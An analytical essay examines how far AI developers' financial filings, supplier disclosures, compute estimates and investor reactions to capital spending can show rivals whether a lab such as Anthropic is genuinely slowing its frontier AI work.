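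The passages quoted from the filings mostly support Mowshowitz's reading. Anthropic told investors that its ability to develop frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". In the November amendment, it added a warning that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safety measures to its models' capabilities. Rijo explains that meeting this definition would trigger extra safety rules. Following those rules might slow the company down, but that is different from a promise to slow down. Mowshowitz's reading also fits Amodei's September essay, which made no promise to slow down alone.

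A prospectus is still a poor guide to a company's full intentions. The company wants to sell shares without being sued, so it has good reason to warn about every risk and little reason to volunteer sacrifices. Mowshowitz himself thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, it may be more willing to slow down than its prospectus suggests. But a cautious rival could not rely on that, because Anthropic could continue at full speed without breaking any promise to investors.

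The warning about acceleration is probably better evidence than a promise would have been. Telling investors that AI may soon transform its own research could help Anthropic sell shares, so the warning is partly in the company's interest. But it also gives regulators and safety advocates reason to ask what the company will do next, and investors could sue if the warning proved materially misleading.

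### Who controls the decision

Outside shareholders can't use their votes to force Anthropic to speed up. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company on its cover as a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who slowed development for safety reasons would therefore have a better defense against angry shareholders than directors of an ordinary company.

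Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, generally chooses the majority of the company's board. The seven co-founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, shortly before the shares began trading, kept this arrangement.

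Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, because they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

This control makes restraint easier both to choose and to abandon, because the founders could lower Anthropic's spending plans or raise them again without fearing that investors would replace them. An ordinary company's forecast is credible partly because its chief executive may lose the job for getting it badly wrong. To judge Anthropic's forecasts, rivals would have to rely more on the founders' reputations and the cost of breaking contracts.

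### Tracing a developer through its suppliers

Rivals learned about one of Anthropic's largest contracts from SpaceX's prospectus, months before Anthropic published its own. The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic was paying SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, as Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports. The computing comes from Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. xAI, the developer of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, originally built it to train its own AI.

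Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of the SpaceX prospectus, reports that the contract runs until May 2029 but that either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Three years of rent would come to $45 billion, but if Anthropic can give notice at any time, it is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion, or 90 days' rent.

Anthropic and SpaceX kept signing deals until October, and the later ones may be harder to leave. But if the later deals have the same exit clause as the earlier ones, the widely quoted totals of $389.9 billion and above include more than $100 billion that Anthropic could drop within three months. A rival should check how easily a company could leave a contract before treating its cancellation as a sacrifice.

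The Colossus rental also shows how one developer's spare capacity can speed up another. By renting out Colossus 1, SpaceX gave up chips it could have used to train Grok. If SpaceX had called this restraint, the claim would have been partly true, but a competitor was now using the chips. SpaceX's past capex would not have changed, and the world's supply of computing for frontier AI would have been about the same.

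If Anthropic decided to slow down and gave notice that it was ending its chip rental, SpaceX would get the chips back in 90 days and could use them for Grok or rent them to OpenAI. Rivals could confirm Anthropic's slowdown from SpaceX's falling revenue, but frontier AI as a whole might not slow much. To slow it overall, Anthropic would have to keep the chips and use them for something else, such as serving customers or safety research. That would be better for the world than canceling, but much harder to verify from financial filings, because Anthropic would still pay the same rent.

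Suppliers' filings can also reveal computing that a developer doesn't pay for in cash. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or IOUs, in place of rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% during what the agreement calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it, so at the normal rate $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.3 billion after three years. A rival that followed only Anthropic's cash payments would miss these chips, but the debt should appear in both companies' accounts.

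Some chip leases go through special-purpose vehicles. When a supplier guarantees such a vehicle's debts or rents, US accounting rules generally require the supplier to disclose the most it might have to pay, so competitors can also look for signs of the order in the supplier's disclosures. Like Alphabet's backstops, the guarantee is also a reason to doubt that the chips would sit idle if the developer stopped paying.

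In the contracts it filed, Anthropic blacked out the price per group of chips and the capacity targets tied to Amazon's funding. The SEC allows this for confidential information that is not material. Landlords have more reason to publish such details, because large leases help them borrow. In December 2025 Hut 8, a listed data center company, announced a 15-year lease worth $7 billion for 245 megawatts in Louisiana. The tenant was Fluidstack, which develops and operates data centers for Anthropic, and Google guaranteed the rent. The building is therefore part of Anthropic's computing supply, but a rival would find it in the filings of up to three other companies and could easily count it more than once.

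Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic but also supply its computing, so they don't need to rely on filings to learn about its use. Anthropic warned investors that these companies may learn about its needs in ways that "could inform their competitive strategies", Forlini reports. Google could probably tell within weeks if Anthropic stopped using a large share of the chips it rents from Google, though it might not know why. OpenAI and the Chinese developers can't see this usage, and Google may not be free to tell them about it.

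### OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories

Competitors know much less about OpenAI, which has put off its listing. Even when it files, they may learn nothing at first, because a company can file confidentially. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, pointed out that Anthropic's confidential filing disclosed no numbers. In a traditional offering, OpenAI would have to make its documents public at least 15 days before it started presenting to investors.

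OpenAI's audited results for 2025 became public through a leak. The writer Ed Zitron obtained them and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Rivals can therefore learn something about OpenAI's computing in 2025 from Microsoft's accounts. That became harder as OpenAI moved work to Oracle and other suppliers, and rivals would need figures every quarter, not from a single leak, to be reassured about restraint.

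Anthropic's filings offer a rare check on leaks and outside estimates. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an investment site's compilation of press reports, put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, while the prospectus gave $4.73 billion. For the second quarter, the company had reportedly projected $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million.

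Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for serving customers. The total of $6.8 billion was about 7% below the roughly $7.3 billion implied by the prospectus. Outsiders can apparently estimate a private developer's total spending on computing fairly well, at least when its investors talk to reporters. An error of 7% could still hide a modest slowdown, and the split between research and serving customers is harder to check.

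The Chinese developers Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax published prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings, and Epoch AI includes both companies in its comparison of research computing with other costs. Outsiders therefore have better official data on how these two divide their spending than on how OpenAI does. But the best-known Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, are private. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026, it did not have to publish what it had spent on computing.

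Tracing such companies through their suppliers works less well in China. Huawei, a leading Chinese maker of AI chips, is not publicly listed. A laboratory may also get computing from a parent company that doesn't publish accounts, or from a state-funded data center without a commercial contract that a listed supplier would report. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its early chips, and no company would have to disclose in its financial filings that DeepSeek had halved its training.

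## From dollars spent to the pace of AI development

Even when a developer's spending is public, a rival has to work out what it implies for the pace of AI development. The money buys chips, which add to those the company already has. The company then uses part of its total computing power for capabilities R&D, the research and training that make its models more capable. The resulting progress depends on the company's algorithms, data and researchers as well as its chips.

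Two equations describe these steps over one year:

*K*₁ = *K*₀ + *D* ÷ *P* − *X* + *N*

progress = *K*₁ × *s* × *e*

- *K*₀ and *K*₁ are the company's installed compute at the start and end of the year, meaning all the computing capacity it has running.
- *D* is what it spent on the capacity that it received and installed during the year.
- *P* is the price of a unit of compute, including a share of the building and power equipment.
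- *X* is the compute it retired.
- *N* is the net amount it gained by renting from other companies or lost by renting to them.
- *s* is the share of its compute that it uses for capabilities R&D.
- *e* is progress per unit of compute.

Rivals can find something close to *D* in a listed company's accounts and make a fair guess at *P*. Companies seldom disclose *s*, and even a developer's own staff can't measure *e* precisely.

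### Spending less while compute grows

Suppose a company starts the year with 150 units of compute and buys 100 more for $100 billion, so it ends with 250. The next year it spends 30% less, but the price per unit also falls by 30%, so its $70 billion again buys 100 units. Installed compute rises from 250 to 350 units, or 40%, despite the cut in spending.

Lower prices explain only part of the increase. At the old price, $70 billion would have bought 70 units, and installed compute would still have grown by 28%. New chips add to the installed stock, so buying fewer slows its growth but doesn't shrink it. If the company retired a tenth of its 250 units each year, it could replace them for $17.5 billion at the lower price. It would have to cut its original $100 billion budget by more than 80% before its installed compute stopped growing.

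The 30% cut does slow the company's growth. If it had spent $100 billion again, it could have bought about 143 units and grown by 57%. But its computing still grew, and a rival would be badly wrong to infer from the cut that it had shrunk.

Actual capex is also less closely tied to chips than in this example. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of it pays for future capacity, such as leases and power contracts, and for maintaining existing systems. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's and Meta's purchases from Nvidia reached about 30% of their capex in 2024. A company that had just finished a round of construction could therefore cut its capex and still buy more chips.

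### Estimating installed compute from outside

Few companies publish how many chips they have, so outsiders must estimate installed compute. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, counted in 8-bit operations.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by starting with the suppliers. It estimates Nvidia's sales from revenue and average prices, "often with significant uncertainty". Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers make up about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them.

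Epoch uses capex mainly to check its estimates of chip ownership. Analysts' figures for 2024 gave Meta about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, the share of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen. Epoch thought this unlikely, so it raised Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue to about 13%. This correction is sensible for estimating chip ownership but would be a poor one for detecting restraint, because it would remove the evidence if Meta really had moved its spending away from chips.

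Owning a chip is also different from using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips start running between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. Allowing for this delay, it estimates that only about 69% of the AI chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were already running. It then estimates how much each parent company gives to its AI laboratory. For developers that rent their chips, it mostly converts disclosed or leaked power figures into chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results for December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents:

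| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Epoch estimated that OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents a year earlier. If that was right, the interval for 2025 is consistent with growth of between 3.2-fold and 5.7-fold. Anyone using these estimates would clearly have seen a year without growth, but could easily have missed a slowdown from fivefold to fourfold growth.

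Estimates of computing capacity based on spending can also differ from those based on power. Anthropic reportedly spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but according to a leaked OpenAI memo, it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of the year. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. A rival that knew exactly what both companies spent could still have misjudged their relative computing capacity by almost a factor of two.

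The estimates are much more precise when a company publishes physical quantities. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, disclosed its chip count and power capacity in its 2025 prospectus and kept publishing the power figure. Epoch's 90% interval for the chips CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025 is 811,000 to 866,000 H100-equivalents, far narrower than the interval for any developer in the table.

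The industry's total capex is a poor guide to frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* concludes that most AI compute is probably used outside the frontier labs. The five medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million.

### Moving compute away from research

Now suppose the company's compute again grows from 250 to 350 units, but the share it uses for capabilities R&D falls from 66% to 20%. Its research compute drops 58%, from 165 units to 70. If the share had stayed at 66%, research compute would have risen to 231 units. Capex is $70 billion in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the difference.

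Proposals to pace AI by reallocating compute involve shifts of this kind. Anthropic published a snapshot of its compute allocation and other measures in September 2026, and said it would expect the numbers to shift if companies coordinated on pacing.

Outside estimates would probably miss such a shift at a large company. Epoch estimates that Google DeepMind used about 46% of the AI chips Google had running at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 32% to 67%. Google could have halved DeepMind's share, from 66% to 33% for example, without leaving that interval. The estimate also counts both chips used for research and chips used to serve DeepMind's models to users, so it would not change if Google moved chips from one use to the other.

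A falling research share doesn't prove a slowdown either. According to Epoch, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. But its total compute had more than quadrupled. Even if OpenAI had used all its compute for research at the end of 2024, half of the 2025 total would still have been more than twice as much.

Delaying a training run is another kind of restraint that capex does not capture. In a comment under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov mentioned that Anthropic had delayed a pretraining run to January 2027, and linked to the part of Amodei's November essay about Anthropic's voluntary actions. Like OpenAI's pause in training, the delay need not change any spending figure, and Anthropic could use the chips for experiments in the meantime.

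### A slowdown over eight quarters

The delay before a decision shows up in a company's accounts depends on what the company has already ordered. According to Epoch AI, a developer can rent computing almost immediately, while buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year. Building a data center takes one to two years, a very large one or a power plant two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory four to five years. Some projects differ greatly from these averages. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, while Epoch expected Meta's Hyperion campus to take four or five years.

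Suppose a hyperscaler decides on the first day of quarter 1 to slow its frontier work. It immediately moves most of its research chips to serving customers. It signs no new orders or leases, but accepts everything it has already ordered. Chips arrive two quarters after they are ordered and take another quarter to install. An ordinary data center takes six quarters to build. The company publishes its results one month after each quarter ends.

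| What changes | First quarter affected | When outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Research share of compute falls | 1 | Not disclosed |
| New chip orders and leases stop | 1 | Month 4, in commitments |
| Server deliveries stop | 3 | Month 10, in capex |
| Installed compute stops growing | 4 | Month 13, if the company publishes its capacity |
| Construction of ordinary data centers ends | 7 | Month 22, in capex |
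| Work on power plants and the largest sites ends | 9 or later | Month 28 or later, in capex |

Management could lower its spending forecast in month 1, when it publishes the previous quarter's results. Otherwise, the earliest evidence is a change in its commitments, about four months after research slows. A cautious rival would wait at least another quarter in case the change only reflected timing. At a developer that reports research costs separately, as Anthropic does, the shift in computing could also appear in month 4.

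Long contracts would lengthen the delays. If the company had ordered several years of chips in advance, as Alphabet has, its server purchases might not fall at any point in the eight quarters. Canceling orders would shorten the delay, but the company would pay fees and lose capacity.

The delays cause more trouble if the company changes its mind. Suppose it returns to full-speed research at the start of quarter 5, which it can do within days because it still has all its chips. Its reported construction spending would keep falling until the results published in month 22, so the accounts would suggest the most restraint about ten months after the restraint had ended. Rivals who waited for that confirmation before slowing down would do so after the company had already returned to full speed.

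### Progress per unit of compute

The last term in the formula, *e*, can change the fastest. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of this compute had typically been too high. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to algorithms.

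The 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN cites. It applies to most of the 2026 models but not necessarily to the largest. Nesov thought Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, had probably used more.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with Anthropic's computing capacity. Epoch's essay on lead times assumes that an H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and that chips run at 30% of full speed. On those assumptions, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could have completed the run in just over three days. Anthropic could have cut its spending drastically and still afforded many such runs. backslashN thought this was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. For the same reason, capex is a weak limit on training.

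Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Their estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) put models and benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had not taken the same tests. Epoch AI combined that scale with data on training compute and found that developers needed about six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older estimate of a threefold annual reduction, but estimates a reduction of between 16-fold and 60-fold. It looked at how quickly later models trained with less compute matched a capability that earlier models had already reached.

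A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that post objected that the result was largely due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, which made the models that later matched them look exceptionally efficient. Catch-up estimates are therefore more useful for judging how fast a follower could close the gap than for judging how fast the leader is moving.

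In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) report a small experiment in which they trained models using different combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers |
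|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | About 1.9-fold | Pretraining at small scale, 2019–2025 |
| Older estimate cited by MIRI | About 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Epoch AI | About 6-fold | Frontier models |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, and they tested the models on fairly easy questions, so their result may not hold at the frontier. If data does matter that much there, some of the most productive spending is counted as research expense and never appears in capex.

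At the rate of algorithmic progress Epoch estimates, a company that kept its training runs the same size for a year could reach a capability that would previously have taken a run six times larger. Capabilities could therefore keep improving even if spending stayed flat. But companies need chips to test ideas for better algorithms, so a spending freeze could also slow algorithmic progress.

### Why a deep cut would still matter

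Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In April, Peter Gostev of Arena AI went further, writing in a post quoted by Axios that "any new capability breakthrough probably came from throwing more compute at it". Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) says that growth in compute has driven much of the progress so far. These views are compatible with Kaplan's account of algorithms if much of the compute is used to find them. Epoch estimated that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs.

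One simple model makes the trade-off explicit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Doubling R&D compute while holding labor constant, including work done by AI, raises the rate of progress by about 37%, so each extra unit of compute helps less than the one before. In the earlier example, where research compute falls from 165 units to 70, progress slows by 32%. The company could offset the whole slowdown by doubling its effective research labor, for example with better AI assistants.

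How much AI assistance already contributes to the pace of AI development is disputed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but its estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks. METR also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations.

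Tadepalli argues that faster researchers would have given Anthropic a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. After accounting for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. His argument covers all R&D compute, while METR ruled out only the part used for training, so they could both be right.

Anthropic's accounts offer some support for Tadepalli. Its spending on research computing grew about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. In the Greenblatt model, a fivefold increase in compute would roughly double the rate of progress with no extra labor, and METR's central estimate of the acceleration was also about twofold. This comparison probably overstates the effect of compute, because new ideas tend to get harder to find and some of the additional compute would have been needed just to maintain the old pace. Still, it suggests that a large cut in research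 computing would have slowed Anthropic considerably.

Some algorithms also work well only in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* credits the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale, and reports that some other innovations barely helped with training. A company that stopped adding compute might therefore get less from new algorithms than past trends suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small. He guesses that companies measure algorithmic gains every few months, too short a time for growth in their training runs to inflate the figures much.

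AI research agents run on chips, so a cut in compute would eventually limit research labor as well as experiments. Newer chips ease this constraint. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold.

A spending cut would have the most effect if it lasted for years while competitors kept expanding. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Suppose one company stops adding research compute while an otherwise identical rival quadruples its own every year. In the Greenblatt model, the first company would progress at 54% of its rival's rate after one year and 29% after two. If it instead tripled its research compute each year, it would progress at 88% of its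 rival's rate after one year.

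## When investors reward or punish a spending cut

A developer that stops buying chips falls behind rivals that keep buying them, but its shareholders may welcome the savings. If they do, the company has a reason to cut spending that has nothing to do with safety. A competitor therefore needs to know roughly how investors respond to spending cuts before it treats one as a sacrifice.

### How investors change the cost of a signal

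A spending cut distinguishes honest companies from dishonest ones only if being believed is worth more than the cut costs an honest company but less than it costs a dishonest one. In the earlier example of a canceled chip order, being believed was worth $8 billion to either company, while canceling cost the company that was slowing down $5 billion and the one that was still racing $14 billion.

Investors add another term, *M*, which is what the company gains from the reaction of its share price. It is negative if the shares fall. With *F* for the fee, *S* and *R* for the capacity's value to a slowing and a racing company, and *B* for the benefit of being believed, the condition becomes:

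*F* + *S* − *M* < *B* < *F* + *R* − *M*

In the example, the cancellation is credible only if *M* is between −$3 billion and $6 billion. If investors' approval were worth $7 billion, canceling would cost the racer a net $7 billion, so it would cancel too. If their disapproval cost $4 billion, canceling would cost the honest company $9 billion, so it would keep its order.

*M* is much smaller than the change in the company's market value, most of which goes to outside shareholders. But managers own shares too, and the company can use more valuable shares to pay staff or buy other businesses. At a company worth $3 trillion, for example, a 9% rise adds $270 billion. If management valued that gain at a twentieth of its size, *M* would be $13.5 billion.

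If a company lowers its forecast without canceling any orders, *F*, *S* and *R* are all about zero and the condition becomes −*M* < *B* < −*M*, which no value of *B* can satisfy. Investors can use a forecast to tell the two kinds of company apart only if the companies differ in some other way, such as how much they gain from being believed or how badly they need a high share price.

### How share prices reacted in 2025 and 2026

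Investors have responded to similar spending news in opposite ways. In October 2025, Alphabet's shares rose after it announced a large increase in planned capex, while Microsoft's and Meta's fell on similar plans, according to Semafor's *Silicon Valley giants announce huge AI spending sprees* (2025). The split was wider on April 29, 2026, when Alphabet and Meta both raised their capex guidance for the year. Alphabet rose almost 7% in after-hours trading and Meta fell more than 6%, Gerut reported. Microsoft, which gave its $190 billion forecast the same day, barely moved.

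Alphabet had better evidence than Meta did that its spending was paying off. Its cloud revenue had grown 63% in a year, and its cloud backlog had nearly doubled in a quarter to $462 billion. An analyst asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, how he would know that Meta was on the way to a healthy return. Zuckerberg called it "a very technical question" and said he was watching whether Meta was on track to build leading models and products. So we can't conclude that Alphabet's shares rose 7% because it was spending more, or that Meta's fell 6% because of its guidance alone.

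In July, Alphabet reported the largest quarterly profit in its history and raised its capex guidance by $15 billion, but its shares fell more than 7%, according to The Daily Upside. A week later, on July 29, Microsoft lowered its capex forecast to $175 billion because of a change in lease accounting. Its shares rose 8% to 10% after hours, depending on when the news report was published.

Microsoft published its results before the call on which it gave guidance, so their effects on the share price can be partly separated. The shares rose nearly 5% soon after the results and as much as 10% once the capex forecast was out, as 李 (2026) reported in *微软未上调2026年资本开支指引，盘后拉涨*. Based on that timing, the call accounts for about half of the peak rise, and the guidance probably for less, because executives also discussed cloud demand.

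Microsoft's results were less impressive than they looked. It earned $4.74 a share against an expected $4.24, but 27 cents of the $4.74 came from unusual accounting gains, mostly on its stake in Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026).

Investors who understood that Microsoft's underlying plans were unchanged were responding only to its not raising its forecast, a week after Alphabet had raised its own. A company racing to build AI could have gotten the same response without canceling any servers.

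The table covers October 2026. The investor reactions come from Moadel's *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (2026) for Meta, 罗's *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期，云收入同比增长103%* (2026) for Alphabet and Microsoft, and D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026) for Amazon.

| Company | Capex guidance for 2026 | Results | Shares |
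|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Bottom of range raised by $5 billion | Better than expected | Down 3% |
| Alphabet | Unchanged | Worse than expected, though cloud revenue rose 103% | Down 9% |
| Microsoft | Cut by $5 billion | Better than expected | Up 3% |
| Amazon | Unchanged | Worse than expected, though cloud revenue rose 39% | Down 7% |

Meta was the only company whose guidance and results pointed in opposite directions, so its fall is the clearest sign in the table that investors disliked higher spending. Alphabet and Amazon might have fallen with any capex guidance, because both missed forecasts. Alphabet earned $2.12 a share when analysts had expected about $3, partly because of losses on its investments. Amazon narrowly missed on revenue and earnings, and its advertising revenue was $19.6 billion against an expected $20.8 billion, according to *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락* (정, 2026).

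Microsoft's $5 billion cut coincided with faster cloud growth and cash capex of $39.4 billion, well below the $45.9 billion analysts had expected. Together, these moved the shares by 3%, so the cut alone was probably worth little to shareholders.

### What event studies found

Researchers can separate spending news from other news more reliably by averaging over many announcements. An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with its normal return over a similar period. The classic event study on this subject, *Corporate Capital Expenditure Decisions and the Market Value of the Firm* (McConnell and Muscarella, 1985), measured two-day returns for 658 announcements of company-wide capital budgets between 1975 and 1981.

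Shares of industrial companies rose an average of 1.21% over two days when the company announced an increase in its capital budget and fell 1.52% when it announced a cut, compared with a normal two-day return of about 0.2%. More than a third of these announcements came out on the same day as other company news, such as earnings or dividends. When McConnell and Muscarella excluded those announcements, the effects were slightly larger, at +1.30% and −1.75%.

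McConnell and Muscarella explained the pattern by what the projects were likely to earn. If a company's projects return more than investors could get elsewhere at the same risk, a bigger budget means more profitable projects than investors had expected, and a smaller one means fewer. Because regulators set utilities' prices so that new investment earns roughly what investors require, changes in a utility's budget should not affect its share price. McConnell and Muscarella found no significant effect for utilities in their full sample.

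One group of industrial companies was more like the technology companies of 2026. Their shares fell by 0.55% when they raised budgets for exploration and development, which is typical of oil and mining. This may be explained by the free cash flow hypothesis, which says that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it anyway, and that investors mark the shares down when they do. Introducing a study of announcements by Australian companies, Brailsford noted that in earlier research, investors' response depended on a company's growth opportunities and cash flow.

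Recent evidence on large technology companies shows the opposite of the average for industrial companies. *AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis at Aalto University in Finland, covers the capex guidance of five American companies from 2019 to 2025. It found that, after allowing for how far earnings had beaten or missed forecasts, shares did better when a company cut its guidance than when it left guidance flat or unclear. Increases had no reliable effect. Whether management said the spending was for AI also made little difference.

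Five companies reporting quarterly for seven years make at most about 140 announcements, and few of those can have been cuts, so the result is tentative. Companies also choose when to cut spending, and are more likely to do it when they think investors will approve. A company that cut for safety reasons might have to do it at a worse time.

The thesis interprets the higher returns as relief that management was controlling its spending, rather than approval of a retreat from AI. If this is right, the explanation for a cut could hurt the share price more than the cut itself. Investors who would welcome "spending discipline" might sell if the chief executive said the company was giving up its place at the frontier. A rival should therefore give more weight to a cut that comes with a safety explanation, provided investors believe the explanation and had not already been asking for lower spending.

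A company could make the cost to its share price easier to see by announcing its slowdown on a day with no other news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Firms’ Simultaneous Release of Information Affects Market Feedback* (2022) describes research finding that managers who look to the share price for feedback on their plans may learn less when the company releases a lot of information at once. Competitors have the same problem when they try to judge the cost of a slowdown announced on results day.

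### Why the same cut can raise one company's value and lower another's

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simplified test of whether AI infrastructure pays for itself:

annual AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + operating costs + cost of capital × capital invested

Suppose a company plans to buy $100 billion of servers that will last six years and cost $10 billion a year to run, and investors require a 9% return. The servers need to bring in about $36 billion a year to earn that return. If the company cancels the purchase, its shares should rise if investors expected the servers to bring in only $30 billion a year, and fall if they expected $45 billion.

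Some of this spending is also defensive, since a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose existing customers and its partnerships with model developers. The company should count the revenue it would lose as part of the return on the servers, so canceling them costs more than it appears to.

A spending cut's effect on long-term growth often matters more than the savings. In a standard textbook formula, a company's value is next year's free cash flow divided by the difference between investors' required return and the cash flow's growth rate. If two companies will each produce $10 billion in free cash flow next year and investors require a 10% return, the company whose cash flow grows at 2% a year forever is worth $125 billion, while the one whose cash flow grows at 8% forever is worth $500 billion.

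Now each makes a cut that saves $20 billion immediately but lowers its growth by one percentage point. The slow grower's value rises by 5%, to $131 billion, while the fast grower's falls by 29%, to $353 billion. No company grows at 8% forever, so the fast grower's loss is exaggerated, but its value would still fall under more realistic assumptions.

Anthropic, which needs rapid growth to pay for its commitments, is closer to the fast grower. SiliconANGLE reported that its valuation rose from $350 billion to $900 billion between April and June 2026. The higher figure was about 19 times its annualized revenue for that quarter, so most of it must have reflected growth that had not happened yet. A spending cut that investors expected to slow Anthropic's growth would probably have been very expensive for the company. That makes it better evidence of restraint than the same cut at Microsoft, as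 long as Anthropic could bear the cost.

Restraint may also cost a company little if it moves chips from research to customers rather than buying fewer. Nadella told analysts in July that when Microsoft gives its research teams more chips for training, it has fewer for cloud customers. During a shortage, giving those chips to customers instead would bring in revenue at once. Investors might well approve, at least until the company's models fell behind.

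### Pressure from cash, lenders and voters

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more cash than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald calculated that those three and Microsoft together had free cash flow of $62.4 billion over the previous 12 months, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Amazon's 12-month figure fell from minus $7.6 billion to minus $42.4 billion in one quarter. Alphabet's quarterly figure was negative for the second time in a row, at minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and the cost of building up stocks of its AI chip systems. Microsoft still had a surplus of $18.6 billion, about 27% less than a year before.

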